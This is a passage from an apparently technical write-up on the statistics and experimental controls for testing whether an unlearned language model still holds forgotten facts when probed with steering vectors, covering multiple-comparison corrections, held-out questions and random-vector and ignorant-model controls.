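Searching over layers makes it less likely that the test will miss a surviving fact, but more likely that it will find something by luck. With 32 layers and 5 strengths there are 160 tests. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁶⁰ ≈ 99.97%

and one should expect eight. Neighbouring layers and strengths give similar results, so the tests aren't really independent. But even if the 160 behaved like only 20 independent tests, the chance of a false alarm would be 64%.

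The problem is worse if the experimenter counts a fact as recovered whenever the right answer appears at any setting. If a model that retains none of the facts produces the right answer by chance at 2% of settings, then across 160 independent settings it would produce the right answer at least once for 96% of the questions. An experimenter who followed Gadgil and colleagues in choosing the best layer for each question afterwards would have the same problem.

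A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each setting needs a p-value of about 0.0003 or lower. This guards against false positives but is strict, especially when the tests overlap.

Another approach is to repeat the whole search with random vectors and compare the best result for the real vector with the best result for each random one. If the real vector were no different from a random one, it would beat all of 99 random vectors only 1% of the time. This comparison accounts for the overlap between settings because every random vector goes through the same search.

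The easiest way to avoid exaggerated results is to choose the layer and strength on one set of questions and test once on another. For example, Xu computed the analogy vector from 600 concepts, chose the layer on 100 more, and reported results on a further 300. Ye and colleagues instead report the best score over all the layers and strengths they searched. That is reasonable for comparing how well different vectors can work, but it would exaggerate the evidence in a test for surviving knowledge.

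In an unlearning test, the held-out questions should also be about different facts, for the same reason as with decoders trained on the forget set.

### Controls for answers that steering supplies

Testing on held-out questions guards against lucky results from the search, but it doesn't rule out a vector that pushes any model toward the right answers. Three further controls address different versions of the second problem.

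Steering with random vectors of the same length shows whether the effect depends on the vector's direction. In Gemma-2-9B, Xu's analogy vector raised the average score from 3.22 to 3.94 out of 5, while random vectors left it at about 3.22. In the experiments of Xiang and colleagues, however, random vectors did raise scores.

A random vector doesn't represent the subject, however, so it can't show how steering toward the subject affects the answers. Testing that requires a model that was never trained on the facts, such as a copy fine-tuned without the forgotten authors. The experimenter can build a vector in that model by the same method and ask the same questions. If steering led the unlearned model to answer 30% of the questions correctly and the comparison model 25%, most of the apparent recovery would come from guesses that the vector had made more likely.

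Steering the ignorant copy with the unlearned model's own vector would also help. If the ignorant copy then gave the answers too, the vector must have supplied them. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because a direction can shift even between closely related models, as Xu's cosines for Gemma-2 show.

The third control is to keep the answers out of the text used to build the vector. An experimenter could build a Harry Potter vector from passages about lessons and Quidditch that never mention Ron, then ask the steered model to name Harry's best friend. If it answers "Ron", the name can't have come from the passages used to build the vector.

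A steering vector can easily include a component for a single word. About a tenth of the length of Xu's analogy vector came from "Imagine", which often opens an analogy, and this component made the text collapse at high coefficients. Xu fixed the collapse by removing the vector's component along the direction that raises the logit for "Imagine".

Removing the answer's direction in the same way is riskier in an unlearning test. A difference vector may contain the unlearned model's own remaining preference for "Ron", which Seyitoğlu and colleagues tried to amplify, and removing that preference could make the test miss a real recovery. Keeping the answer out of the source text avoids this risk, because any preference for "Ron" in the vector must then have come from the model.
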